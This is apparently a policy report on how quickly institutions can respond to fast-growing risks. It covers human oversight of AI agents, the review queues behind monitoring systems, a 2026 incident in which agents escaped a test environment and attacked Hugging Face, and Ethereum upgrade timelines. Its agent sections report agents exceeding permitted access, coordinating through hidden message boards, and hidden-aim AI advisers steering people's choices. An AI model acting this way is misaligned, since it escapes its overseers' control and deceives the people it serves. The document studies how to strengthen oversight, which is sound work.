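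A forecast prevents the swings but doesn't undo the harm that builds up before the first measure takes effect. It also needs an accurate picture of the present, which may be hard to get. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (2020) found that confirmed Covid-19 cases reflected the state of the epidemic about 11 days earlier, a delay long enough to cause a serious error in estimating the current level of infection.

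Errors in the growth rate are worse, because they compound. A community that plans a 13.5-month upgrade assuming a seven-month doubling time will prepare for a problem 3.8 times as large as today's. If the doubling time is four months, the problem will be about 10 times as large, and the preparations will be too small by a factor of 2.7.

### Reasons to doubt the model

The weakest step is inferring harm from benchmarks. An AI system that can complete tasks twice as long can't necessarily steal twice as much money or defraud twice as many people. If harm grew only with the square root of the time horizon, it would double every eight months, and the 24-month figure would fall from 64 to 8. If it grew with the square, the figure would be 4,096. There is no good evidence for either relationship. Harm could also stay near zero until agents pass some threshold of skill and then jump, in which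 case no doubling time would describe it.

The choice of measure changes the answer too. The Centre for Future Generations combines estimates of growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency to get a 12- to 15-fold gain each year, or a doubling about every three months. But these are inputs to AI development, so their growth is an even less direct measure of harm.

Benchmarks exaggerate what AI systems can do in real work, but this matters less. Pellis and colleagues note that if health authorities miss a constant share of cases, the trend is still correct. Likewise, if an agent's real time horizon is always a thirtieth of its benchmark horizon, both double at the same rate. The exaggeration affects the model only if it changes over time. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks recently grew more slowly than the benchmark trend, which is a reason to think the exaggeration might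 be changing.

Many rules don't depend on how capable AI systems are. A law that makes a company liable for thefts by its agents applies equally to clumsy agents and skilled ones, and a court's power to freeze stolen money doesn't lapse when a new model comes out. Such rules can take years to write and still be useful for decades, though there may eventually be more cases than the courts can handle. The doubling time matters for rules that specify a level of capability or require a safeguard that only works against weaker systems.

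Growth may also slow, as it does in epidemics when people become immune or more cautious. *A feedback SIR (fSIR) model highlights advantages and limitations of infection-dependent mitigation* (2020) simulates an epidemic in which people reduce contact as infections rise. When their information was seven days old, the peak was less than 10% higher than with no delay, and at 14 days it was 25% higher. Unchecked growth at the three-day doubling time measured by Pellis and colleagues would have multiplied cases about 25 times in those 14 days. Even so, the 25% increase cancelled the reduction in the peak that caution had achieved.

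For AI, nobody knows when growth will slow, or whether it will speed up first. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to eight after a year, total growth over 24 months would be about 23-fold instead of 64-fold. If it shortened to two months, the total would be 512-fold. During a 33-day response that began today, growth would be 1.2-fold in both cases, because the response would end long before the doubling time changed.

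## Human review of running AI agents

Oversight latency is the part of the response delay that people spend noticing, reviewing and stopping what a running AI system does. It has four parts. Alert time runs from the agent's action until a monitoring system or a person flags it. Queue time runs from then until a reviewer opens the flag. Judgement time is the time the reviewer takes to decide whether anything is wrong, and intervention time is the time it then takes to stop the agent. Together they make up most of the delay when an agent acts every few seconds, though they would be a small part of the delay in a rule change that takes months.

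In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had reached an outside chatbot without permission. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Judgement and intervention therefore took up almost 90% of the delay of about 2 hours 48 minutes, and a monitor twice as fast would have saved about seven minutes.

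### Time-to-review-and-patch

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, use "handoff" to mean that AI companies are gradually delegating their own research and development to AI agents, which could continue until no person directs, reviews or authorises the work. They want governments to be able to track the handoff, and one measure they propose is time-to-review-and-patch, which adds together the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix.

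Companies would report these lags to the US government under a common standard, and independent assessors would check the reports. Companies would separately count the flags that AI agents resolve without a person. If the total lag suddenly grew, officials would know that reviewers were overloaded and could consider stepping in.

The last of the three lags combines the time taken to judge the behaviour with the time taken to intervene, so it does not show which caused the delay. In the September incident, the reviewer may have needed two hours to decide that the behaviour was serious, or may have known at once and spent two hours finding someone who could end the run. Clearer criteria would help in the first case and an improved off switch in the second, so companies should report the two times separately.

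The available data are scattered. Anthropic has said that its staff almost always review a flagged transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. Pistillo and colleagues want it to report how soon it fixes the problems, too. They infer from OpenAI's documents that its monitors read a conversation within about 30 minutes of its end, and that staff should then dismiss a flag or pause the agent within another 30 minutes. Because the first limit runs from the end of the conversation, an agent that works for hours could do a lot before a monitor reads it.

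People review very few of the transcripts that the monitors scan. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and staff review about 50, or one in every one to two million of all those scanned. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding transcripts reached human review. The companies' figures aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform. Most transcripts are presumably harmless, so a low share isn't necessarily a failure, but it makes human review depend almost entirely on the monitors selecting the right transcripts.

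### Approval before an action or review afterwards

A company can avoid much of this delay by having the software that turns a language model's output into actions hold an action until a person approves it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such checkpoints as a way to limit how much an agent can decide and do by itself.

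Approving an agent's action differs from approving its access in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which determines what data a system may see, from action control, which applies when the system acts. An agent with access to data may still need approval for each action.

Requiring human approval slows an agent down. Suppose a job consists of 100 actions that take ten seconds each. Without approvals, it takes about 17 minutes. If each action waits two minutes for a person, the job takes more than three and a half hours. If only the five riskiest actions need approval, it takes about 27 minutes.

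Companies have a strong incentive to remove these waits. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that around 80% of the time in sessions with its Claude models is spent waiting for human input. Eliminating all of that waiting would make the work five times as fast, but the real gain would be smaller because some of the waiting is for instructions that only a person can give.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, but everything it does before someone intervenes takes effect. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take about 1,000 actions in the 2 hours 48 minutes that the September incident lasted. If a reviewer must approve each action beforehand, harmful actions take effect only when the reviewer wrongly approves them. The reviewer can still miss a harmful plan whose steps look harmless one at a time.

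Whether people should review an agent's action before or after it happens depends mainly on whether they can undo it. Later review can't prevent irreversible harm, such as a payment to a thief. Draft code can wait for a reviewer as long as nobody runs it first. Software can block a suspicious action automatically, but the agent may keep trying other routes while people are still reading the first alert.

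### When reviewers fall behind

How long an alert takes to clear depends on how close reviewers are to their limit. Suppose alerts arrive at an average rate λ, and a team can clear them in order at an average rate μ. In the simplest model, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(μ − λ).

The formula holds because, when λ is below μ, the number of unfinished alerts rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back over a long period. Having n + 1 alerts is therefore λ/μ times as likely as having n, which makes the average number of unfinished alerts λ/(μ − λ). Dividing this by the arrival rate gives the average time each alert spends in the system. Once λ reaches μ, the backlog grows without limit.

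For a team that can clear 10 alerts an hour, the results are as follows.

| Alerts per hour | Average time until the review is finished |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 10 hours |
| 10 or more | grows without limit |

A review takes this team six minutes on average, so at eight alerts an hour, an alert spends 24 of its 30 minutes waiting. The reviewers are idle a fifth of the time, but cutting staff so that capacity falls from 10 reviews an hour to 9 would double the total delay. Raising capacity to 12 would halve the delay. If 12 alerts arrived an hour, the original team would fall 48 alerts behind in a day, and a new alert would then wait almost five hours.

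If a company's agents, and therefore its alerts, doubled every four months, the team would go from eight alerts an hour to ten in about 39 days, using up its spare capacity. Hiring and training another reviewer could easily take longer.

Real alerts also tend to arrive in bursts, because one incident sets off many. If 100 alerts arrived at once on top of the usual eight an hour, the team would need 50 hours to clear the backlog. In a more extreme example from Pistillo and colleagues, an incident produces 5,000 flags and people can review only 50 a week, so clearing them would take almost two years.

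That example probably exaggerates the problem. Anthropic's staff review fifty transcripts after automated filtering, but nobody has shown that they couldn't review more, as the paper acknowledges. Flags from one incident also share a cause, so a reviewer who recognises it can stop the whole group of agents without judging each flag. But the flag that would reveal the cause could sit unread near the back of the queue, so the order of review may matter more than the total.

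Approving every action would be much harder. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, agents took 7,677 recorded actions on the busiest day of their attack on Hugging Face, about one every 11 seconds. At a minute per action, keeping up would take six reviewers on duty at all times.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Reviewers who are short of time can shorten the queue by reading less carefully, which reduces the delay but lets more harm through. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them properly, makes this more likely. So does approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

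In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, experts made judgement calls about research with the help of AI agents. The experimenters had secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and the participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it unaided; if there had been two equally attractive options, for example, half would have. Still, an adviser with a hidden aim seems able to get its way most of the time while a person formally makes the decision.

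The trial concerned advice, so it provides little evidence about fatigue. The evidence for fatigue at AI companies is weaker. Anthropic has acknowledged that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", but it gave no measured rate.

Testing reviewers would better show how well they catch problems. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They also propose giving managers deliberately flawed proposals to see how many they reject. US airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays.

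Apollo has run planted-flaw tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published one for its human reviewers. Apollo may benefit if governments require more testing, but the argument for testing is sound. A company that reported only its review times could improve them by approving everything immediately. A planted-flaw test would expose this, although it would probably overstate how much reviewers catch, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

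### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software weaknesses when they broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

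OpenAI had several warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face on July 11. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, along with instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.

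That was 14 days before the intrusion. The alert worked and a person reviewed it, so a faster monitor or a shorter queue would not have helped. The reviewer misjudged it, which is understandable because activity that looks like hacking is normal in a hacking test.

On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, responders found signs of a serious compromise and took the affected service offline. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or its significance, although the staff who investigated the June 27 alert had already found it. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had regained internet access. OpenAI now acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

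OpenAI's response to the intrusion itself was slow mainly because of the first stage.

| Stage | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | July 11: agents enter Hugging Face's systems | July 19: OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 8 days |
| Queue | July 19: alert | July 19: investigation begins | under a day |
| Judgement | July 19: investigation begins | July 20: OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | about 1 day |
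| Intervention | July 20: link established | July 23: OpenAI reports the main family of models shut down | 3 days |

The sequence took 12 days, eight of them before the alert. The stages overlapped, since OpenAI began stopping evaluation runs on July 19, before it knew about the connection to Hugging Face. It also found another copy of a model from the same family, which it shut down on July 29. It later paused some of its other training.

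Even the eight-day figure makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. Unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered the alert on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates this contact to July 16. OpenAI took another three or four days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

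Hugging Face reacted faster. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company cut off the agents on July 13, two days after they entered its main systems. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI system that sorts security signals spotted the attack. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, a job it says would usually take days.

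Hugging Face lost some of the advantage when commercial AI models refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an openly available model on its own computers and advises others to have one ready before an incident. The intrusion also spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests the earlier arrangement was too slow.

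Something besides human action may have helped end the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, the day before Hugging Face cut off access, and couldn't determine why. If those runs had continued, the agents might have done much more damage in two days.

These intervals depend partly on the companies' own accounts. METR's investigators did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the dates of its response come from OpenAI. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' openness four weeks before the full report appeared on August 26. The starting date is also debatable. Hugging Face's reconstruction places the first recovered action on July 9, which would make OpenAI's alert time ten days.

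OpenAI could probably have shortened that time. It had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. The test used a known attack, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised on ordinary days. But with an alert within minutes, judgement and intervention would have been the longest stages, as they were in September.

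Hugging Face could detect the agents itself. An organisation without that ability can't begin its own response until the AI company notices the problem and warns it. The incidents that Pistillo and colleagues list include a BBC report of an OpenAI agent that infiltrated an Australian government website and a Fortune report that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. A measure that ends when the company stops its agent would miss this delay, so companies should also report how long they take to tell the people affected.

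### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

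For most remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, the article requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, it does not specify whether review comes before or after the action.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Many agents will fall outside them even then. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the justice system. A general-purpose coding agent may meet neither condition.

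Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly because it assumes that a system's limits are clear when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that everyone involved has a distinct role. Agents change their plans as they work and are meant to work largely without people. Responsibility is also spread among the company that trains the model, the one that builds the agent and the one that uses it. As a result, the person who can stop an agent may lack the information to decide when to do so.

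Article 14 is more flexible than this criticism might suggest. It requires oversight proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve every step. A company could require human approval for irreversible actions, monitor the rest and keep a reliable way to stop the agent. That seems feasible for one agent with a well-defined job. It would be much harder for hundreds of agents that pass work to one another, because stopping one leaves the others running.

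A more serious weakness is that the article sets no time limit. Pressing a stop button hours after the first alert might satisfy a literal reading, but would be useless against an agent that can do irreversible harm in minutes. Regulators could set a maximum time between the first alert and stopping the agent, and require companies to prove in unannounced drills that they can meet it. Intervention is probably the easiest stage to shorten this way, since it requires a working off switch and someone with the authority to use it at any hour. Judgement is harder to speed up by rule, because reviewers can always meet a deadline by looking less closely.

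## How a planned hard fork is made

A planned Ethereum upgrade begins as a set of written proposals and ends when thousands of separately owned computers switch to new rules at the same block. The most recent upgrade, Fusaka, went live on December 3, 2025. If Glamsterdam follows in late January or early February 2027, as CryptoPotato expects, the gap will be about 14 months.

A new idea takes longer than that, because developers choose the contents of one upgrade before finishing the previous one. According to EtherWorld's *Glamsterdam Timeline Extended for In-Depth EIP Review*, the window for proposing Glamsterdam's main features closed on June 20, 2025. A feature proposed that day would reach users about 19 months later, and a problem that doubled every four months would grow about 27-fold in that time.

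The steps overlap, but they run roughly in this order.

| Step | Who can block it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Written proposal | Hardly anyone, though it goes nowhere without supporters | Varies widely |
| Selection on developer calls | Software teams, or a determined group of objectors | About six months for Glamsterdam |
| Building and private test networks | Any major software team that isn't ready | About a year for Glamsterdam |
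| Public test networks | The developers jointly, if someone finds a fault | Two to four months |
| Release and installation | Software teams, then operators with over a third of the stake | About a month for Fusaka |

### Choosing the contents

An Ethereum Improvement Proposal, or EIP, describes a change in enough detail for programmers to build it. Anyone can write one and propose it for a particular upgrade. Its supporters then argue for it on the All Core Developers calls, regular public meetings of the teams that write Ethereum's software. The developers can decline a proposal, mark it "considered" or mark it "scheduled". The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026), an update from the nonprofit that funds much of the network's research, explains that scheduled features will almost certainly be in the upgrade. Whether considered features are included still depends on how hard they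 are to build and how well they fit with the rest of the upgrade.

The developers decide by rough consensus rather than by vote. A feature stays out until they agree to include it, so objectors can block it by preventing agreement. Blockworks' *Ethereum consensus shifts on EVM upgrade* describes how EOF, a new format for contract code, was dropped from Fusaka this way after years of work. Tim Beiko, who coordinated the discussion, opened it by asking for a very high bar because "when we ship something, we cannot revert that." Opponents, including application developers and the team behind the programming language Vyper, said EOF would add complexity and break existing applications. Supporters offered a compromise that one of them said would delay a Fusaka test network by only a couple of weeks, but it didn't win enough people over.

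The developers postponed the decision on Glamsterdam's main features from July 17 to mid-August 2025 to allow more time for review. By October 1 they had chosen two, according to *Checkpoint #6* (Nixo, 2025). One adds to Ethereum's rules an existing division of labour, in which one party assembles a block and another proposes it. The other lists the data each block touches, so that nodes can process transactions in parallel. Developers were still sorting through smaller features on a December 4 call (*All Core Devs*, 2025).

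Adding features can also cause delays later. FOCIL, a proposed feature, would make it harder for the parties that assemble blocks to leave out valid transactions. In late 2025 Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, shared other developers' concern that including FOCIL could delay the Glamsterdam upgrade beyond 2026. The developers left it for the following upgrade, Hegotá, but Glamsterdam still slipped into 2027.

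### Building the same upgrade many times

Every Ethereum node runs two programs, known as clients. The execution client processes transactions, and the consensus client agrees with other nodes on which blocks to accept. Independent teams write competing versions of both. *glamsterdam-devnet-11 spec* (2026), a plan for a practice network in September 2026, lists six consensus clients and seven execution clients. Each must work with every client of the other kind, which makes 42 combinations.

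The duplication protects the network from a bug in any one program. Validators with two-thirds of the stake must agree before a block becomes final, so a faulty client can stop blocks from being finalized if validators with more than a third of the stake use it. New Week in Ethereum (2025) put the most popular execution client at about 41% in October 2025 and the most popular consensus client at about 43%, both above that threshold. An upgrade therefore has to wait for the slowest team whose users the network needs to finalize blocks.

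Splitting block production between two parties was the hardest part of Glamsterdam because nearly every component had to handle one of them failing to do its job. *Checkpoint #9* said in April 2026 that this was proving harder than developers had expected, and Nixo commented there that a launch by the end of June was unlikely. Later that month, just over 100 contributors met for a week in Svalbard to work on the upgrade. Beiko (2026) lists final numbers for new storage fees among the results in *Soldøgn Interop Recap*.

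Developers first run the unfinished software on private test networks, which each have a limited purpose and may last only days. The September network let outside companies rehearse the switch. Its plan excluded simulated attacks, which stayed on Platåberget, a public network that had been running since August. In *Announcing the Platåberget Testnet* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation promised to keep that network running for a few months so that application developers could find out what would break.

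### Public tests, release and activation

The upgrade then goes to longer-lived public test networks, which work like Ethereum but use worthless currency. Fusaka reached Holesky on October 1, 2025, Sepolia on October 14 and Hoodi on October 28, following a timetable recorded in Christine D. Kim's call notes. It reached the main network 63 days after the Holesky test. According to The Defiant, this stage usually takes two to four months. Glamsterdam reached Sepolia on October 6 and, even with its postponement, will take nearly four months to reach the main network. That is within the usual range, so earlier work took up most of its 14 months.

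Problems on a test network can delay an upgrade. Before the Pectra upgrade of May 2025, the Holesky test network had more than a million validators queuing to leave, a backlog that could have taken over a year to clear. Blockworks' *Ethereum core developers choose stability over speed* reports that the developers set up Hoodi to replace Holesky and postponed Pectra. Some teams that build staking services wanted a quicker, riskier option, but the core developers effectively overruled them. People who depend on an upgrade can argue on these calls but have no veto.

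If the tests go well, the client teams choose an activation time and write it into their software. According to Blockworks' *Fusaka upgrade on track as devs eye December mainnet fork*, the teams planned to have Fusaka release candidates ready on November 3, which would give operators a month to install them. The new rules took effect automatically on December 3.

Calling off an activation also requires new software. CoinGape's *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Upgrade Over EIP-8037 Risks* (2026) reports that when developers cancelled the Hoodi test four days before it was due, operators had to install versions without the October 26 date. Four days may be enough on a test network, but a late cancellation on the main network could split the chain if some operators missed the message.

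If validators with more than a third of the stake refused to upgrade, the new chain couldn't finalise its blocks. Blockworks quotes a coordinator who reported 99% validator participation on Sepolia after the Fusaka test. But a small group of approved organisations runs Sepolia's validators, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly thousands of independent operators would upgrade.

### The flaw that delayed Glamsterdam

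Ethereum measures computation and storage in units called gas. Each transaction has a gas limit, and if an operation runs out, it fails and the network undoes its effects. Two proposals in Glamsterdam, EIP-8037 and EIP-8038, change how much gas is needed to store and read data. The storage gas for creating a contract, for instance, rises from 32,000 units to 183,600. Developers want to roughly triple the network's basic capacity, and without higher gas requirements, the data that every node must keep would grow too quickly.

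Raising a price can change what a contract does as well as what it costs. Some contracts call another contract, catch any failure and continue. Their developers sometimes rely on too little gas being left to continue after a failed call, so that the network undoes the whole transaction. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum zieht die Notbremse* explains that, under the new rules, enough gas could remain for the contract to record the failure permanently. An attacker might exploit this by supplying too little gas, so that a contract marks a valid payment as failed. A contract with a fixed gas budget might also fail at a valid operation, because writing to a new storage slot could take 110,020 units of gas in some conditions instead of 22,100.

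The Ethereum Foundation had already looked for damage of this kind. In August it replayed past transactions under the new prices and sorted them by whether they ended the same way, succeeded with some difference, needed a higher gas limit, or failed even with one. The Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) reports that most transactions were unaffected and that staff were contacting the teams with the worst problems. The method was sensible, but it did not test new transactions that an attacker might write to exploit the new rules.

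ChainSecurity published its analysis on October 13, more than five months after the Svalbard meeting had settled the fees, but the developers took only nine days after that to cancel the Hoodi test. At that point the firm had demonstrated the mechanism but hadn't shown that anyone could attack a particular application. By November 6, the developer Marius van der Wijden had written in a post, summarised in the Ethereum Foundation's *Research & Development*, that ChainSecurity had found a few projects that would be vulnerable.

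Glamsterdam had already missed one target, and the postponement moved it past 2026. But the owners of vulnerable contracts needed the extra time, because many contracts can't be edited once they're on the blockchain. A team may have to publish a replacement and persuade its users to switch to it.

Contract owners could have had that time without a slower process. Notes from *Glamsterdam Repricings #5, April 1, 2026* (2026) show that developers were already debating how to return storage gas after a failed operation. If the developers had commissioned an outside review once the Svalbard meeting settled the numbers, contract owners could have made repairs while the client teams finished the rest of Glamsterdam, and the upgrade might have been both safer and earlier.

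The weakness won't exist on the main network until the new rules take effect, so contract owners have time to prepare that they wouldn't have with an ordinary bug. They may have little time after that. AI agents cost $1.22 per contract in Xiao and colleagues' tests. At that rate, someone could check all 15,000 contracts that van der Wijden thinks might be affected for about $18,000 and have a list of targets ready on the day of activation. The owners can run the same search first.

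### A faster lane for a few numbers

Fusaka introduced a quicker procedure for one kind of change. Networks built on top of Ethereum post temporary data to it in packets called blobs, and the rules set a target and a maximum number of blobs per block. A blob-parameter-only fork changes only these two numbers and a related fee setting.

The developers scheduled two such forks to follow Fusaka. The forks raised the maximum from 9 blobs to 15 on December 9, 2025, and to 21 on January 7, 2026, more than doubling it within five weeks. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #7* (2025) says operators needed only one software update for Fusaka and both increases.

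Raising capacity in small steps also lets developers see how the network performs before raising it again. An engineer on one of the client teams told Blockworks that the same procedure could lower the number of blobs if performance suffered. A mistake in setting capacity is therefore much easier to correct than one in the design of contract code, because applications soon depend on whatever developers have released.

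These are still hard forks, since a node with the old settings would reject a block with more blobs than those settings allow. They are fast because developers have designed, built and tested the mechanism beforehand. An increase that nobody had scheduled would still need agreement, a new release and time for operators to install it. The procedure removes most of the building stage but not the last month or so of the process.

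*Failure modes in EIP-8037 and state-gas scaling* suggests extending it to the amount of storage gas available in each block. That would help if demand for storage was higher or lower than developers expected. It wouldn't have fixed the flaw ChainSecurity found, which was in how the rules treat leftover gas.

Validators can change the gas limit, the cap on how much work a block can contain, without a fork. Each block can move the limit by just under 0.1%, so raising it from 60 million to the 200 million planned for after Glamsterdam would take about four hours if every validator agreed. Capacity can be adjusted this way because it is a single number that validators can lower again. A change such as replacing the network's digital signatures would need the full hard fork process.

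### Bitcoin's two soft forks

Bitcoin's last two major upgrades were soft forks, which old nodes still accept. Even so, they took longer than Glamsterdam will have taken, counting from the deadline for Glamsterdam's main features.

| Upgrade | First public proposal | Active | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegWit | December 2015 | August 24, 2017 | about 20 months |
| Taproot | January 2018 | November 14, 2021 | about 46 months |

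SegWit fixed a flaw that let people alter a transaction's identifier, and it made room for more transactions in each block. The main Bitcoin software included it from October 2016, but it could take effect only when miners signaled support in 95% of blocks over about two weeks. Support stayed far below that for months. Some users then threatened to reject any block without the signal from August 1, 2017, while businesses and miners negotiated a separate deal, and the miners gave in. The dispute accounts for about ten of the 20 months.

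Taproot, which made complex transactions cheaper and more private, met little resistance. Miners approved it on June 12, 2021, six weeks after signalling began, and the software then delayed activation by five months so that people could prepare. Yet Taproot took more than twice as long as SegWit, mostly because developers spent three years designing, reviewing and discussing it before miners could approve it. Much of Bitcoin's slowness therefore has little to do with political conflict. Taproot was also less urgent, because nobody lost money waiting for it, while full blocks and rising fees had created pressure to adopt SegWit.

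The comparison makes Ethereum look somewhat faster than it is, because people had discussed some of Glamsterdam's main ideas for years before the 2025 deadline. But Ethereum's regular calls and named upgrades give developers a date to argue about, and Bitcoin has no equivalent. Having such a date probably affects speed more than whether a fork is hard or soft.

### When an outside technology sets the deadline

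Developers can usually postpone an upgrade without losing much, but the deadline for preparing for quantum computers depends on how quickly other people build them. A blockchain account has a private key, which signs transactions, and a public key, which lets others check them. Someone with a large quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. *how to hard fork to save most users funds* notes that an Ethereum account reveals its public key the first time it sends a transaction, so most users would be exposed.

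The Ethereum Foundation may bring forward its 2029 deadline. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation doubles protocol security team, calls AI a 'more urgent risk'* (2026) reports that Justin Drake, one of the Foundation's researchers, has proposed December 2028, and that the Foundation will review the timetable in January 2027. Ethlabs argues for 2027, partly because other institutions have moved their dates, according to The Block's *Ethlabs proposes advancing Ethereum's post-quantum to 2027, citing AI acceleration* (2026). The US government brought its target forward from 2035 to 2030, and Google aims for 2029.

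Ethereum's recent pace shows how quickly developers would have to work to meet these dates. If Glamsterdam arrives in February 2027 and later upgrades follow at 14-month intervals, Hegotá would arrive in April 2028 and the next upgrade in June 2029. Both would be in time for the Foundation's deadline but too late for the one Ethlabs proposes. But Fusaka followed Pectra by only seven months. At that pace Hegotá could arrive in September 2027, which is presumably why Ethlabs wants to limit it to what the change requires. Ethlabs has withdrawn its own proposal for faster blocks, and it argues that changing course later, with the upgrade half built, would be far more disruptive.

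Seven months seems optimistic for an upgrade of this size. "This upgrade is harder than the Merge, and we have less time", the Foundation says in a statement quoted in CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Foundation Isn't Waiting for Quantum Computers to Become a Threat*. The Merge, the 2022 switch from miners to validators, took years of testing. One standard quantum-resistant signature takes up 2,420 bytes, about 38 times the size of a current signature. When Solana, another blockchain, tried quantum-resistant signatures on a test network, processing speed reportedly fell by around 90%. Wallets, staking services and contracts must also change. Ethlabs allows for some of this by separating a first stage, when users have a safe way to protect their accounts, from a later one, when the network runs at full capacity with the new signatures.

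The developers' priorities have changed faster than their software. On the December 2025 call, they declined to include a quantum-resistant signature scheme called Falcon in Glamsterdam. In April 2026, *Checkpoint #9* noted growing interest in quantum resistance but no standalone proposal. By November, the developers were discussing whether to give up Hegotá's main feature for it.

AI is part of the reason. The Foundation now calls it a more urgent risk than quantum computing, because models find bugs in widely used software faster than people can review them and have begun to improve on decades-old algorithms. Models might eventually weaken the mathematics behind today's signatures without any quantum computer. Nobody has shown that this is close, but Ethlabs argues that the date has become harder to predict. That is a good reason to prepare early, though a rushed replacement could introduce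 bugs that the same models could find. The Foundation has doubled its protocol security team. However, membership of Protocol Guild, a group that funds core developers, has fallen 9.5% to 172, and one of its organisers warned that a shortage of money could slow upgrades.

On Bitcoin, nobody has the authority to set even an internal deadline. Developers published a draft for a more quantum-resistant type of address, BIP 360, in mid-2024. Another draft, from July 2025, would forbid payments to vulnerable addresses three years after the new type became available, and make any coins left in them unspendable two years after that. If BIP 360 took as long as Taproot, it would become available in spring 2028 and the migration would end in 2033, three years after the US government's target. Both chains might have to fall back on an emergency fork if a capable quantum computer arrived before they had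 migrated.

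## Emergency forks, halts and freezes

Blockchain communities can act much faster in an emergency than on a planned upgrade. Bitcoin's miners erased 184 billion counterfeit coins in about 15 hours in 2010, and in 2026 nine people moved $71 million out of a thief's account with a single transaction. Ethereum took 33 days to reverse the 2016 theft from The DAO, but the thief couldn't move the stolen money in the meantime.

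### The theft from The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. An investor who wanted to leave could "split" from it, which moved that investor's share of the ether into a new contract called a child DAO. The code sent the ether first and set the investor's balance to zero only at the end, as an analysis by the security company WithSecure (2016) shows. On June 17, 2016, an attacker called the split function again from inside the first call, before the balance had changed, and collected the same share many times.

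Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the theft at about 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 million to $60 million and roughly a third of the fund. The attacker couldn't spend the ether yet because it was in a child DAO, and nothing could leave a new child DAO until its creation window closed, about 27 days later.

Ethereum's co-founder explained this in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) the same day, while the attacker was still draining the fund. He also relayed a proposal for a soft fork, under which miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. This would hold the money past the 27 days without reversing anything. A group of friendly hackers then needed neither a vote nor new rules to move the rest of the fund, originally worth about $100 million, into a contract they controlled,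 because they used the attacker's method.

The soft fork needed a vote by miners. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) announced the software for it on June 24. Miners who supported the fork would lower the gas limit from 4.7 million. The freeze would take effect if the limit was at or below 4 million at block 1,800,000, expected around June 30. Miners who didn't update their software counted as opponents.

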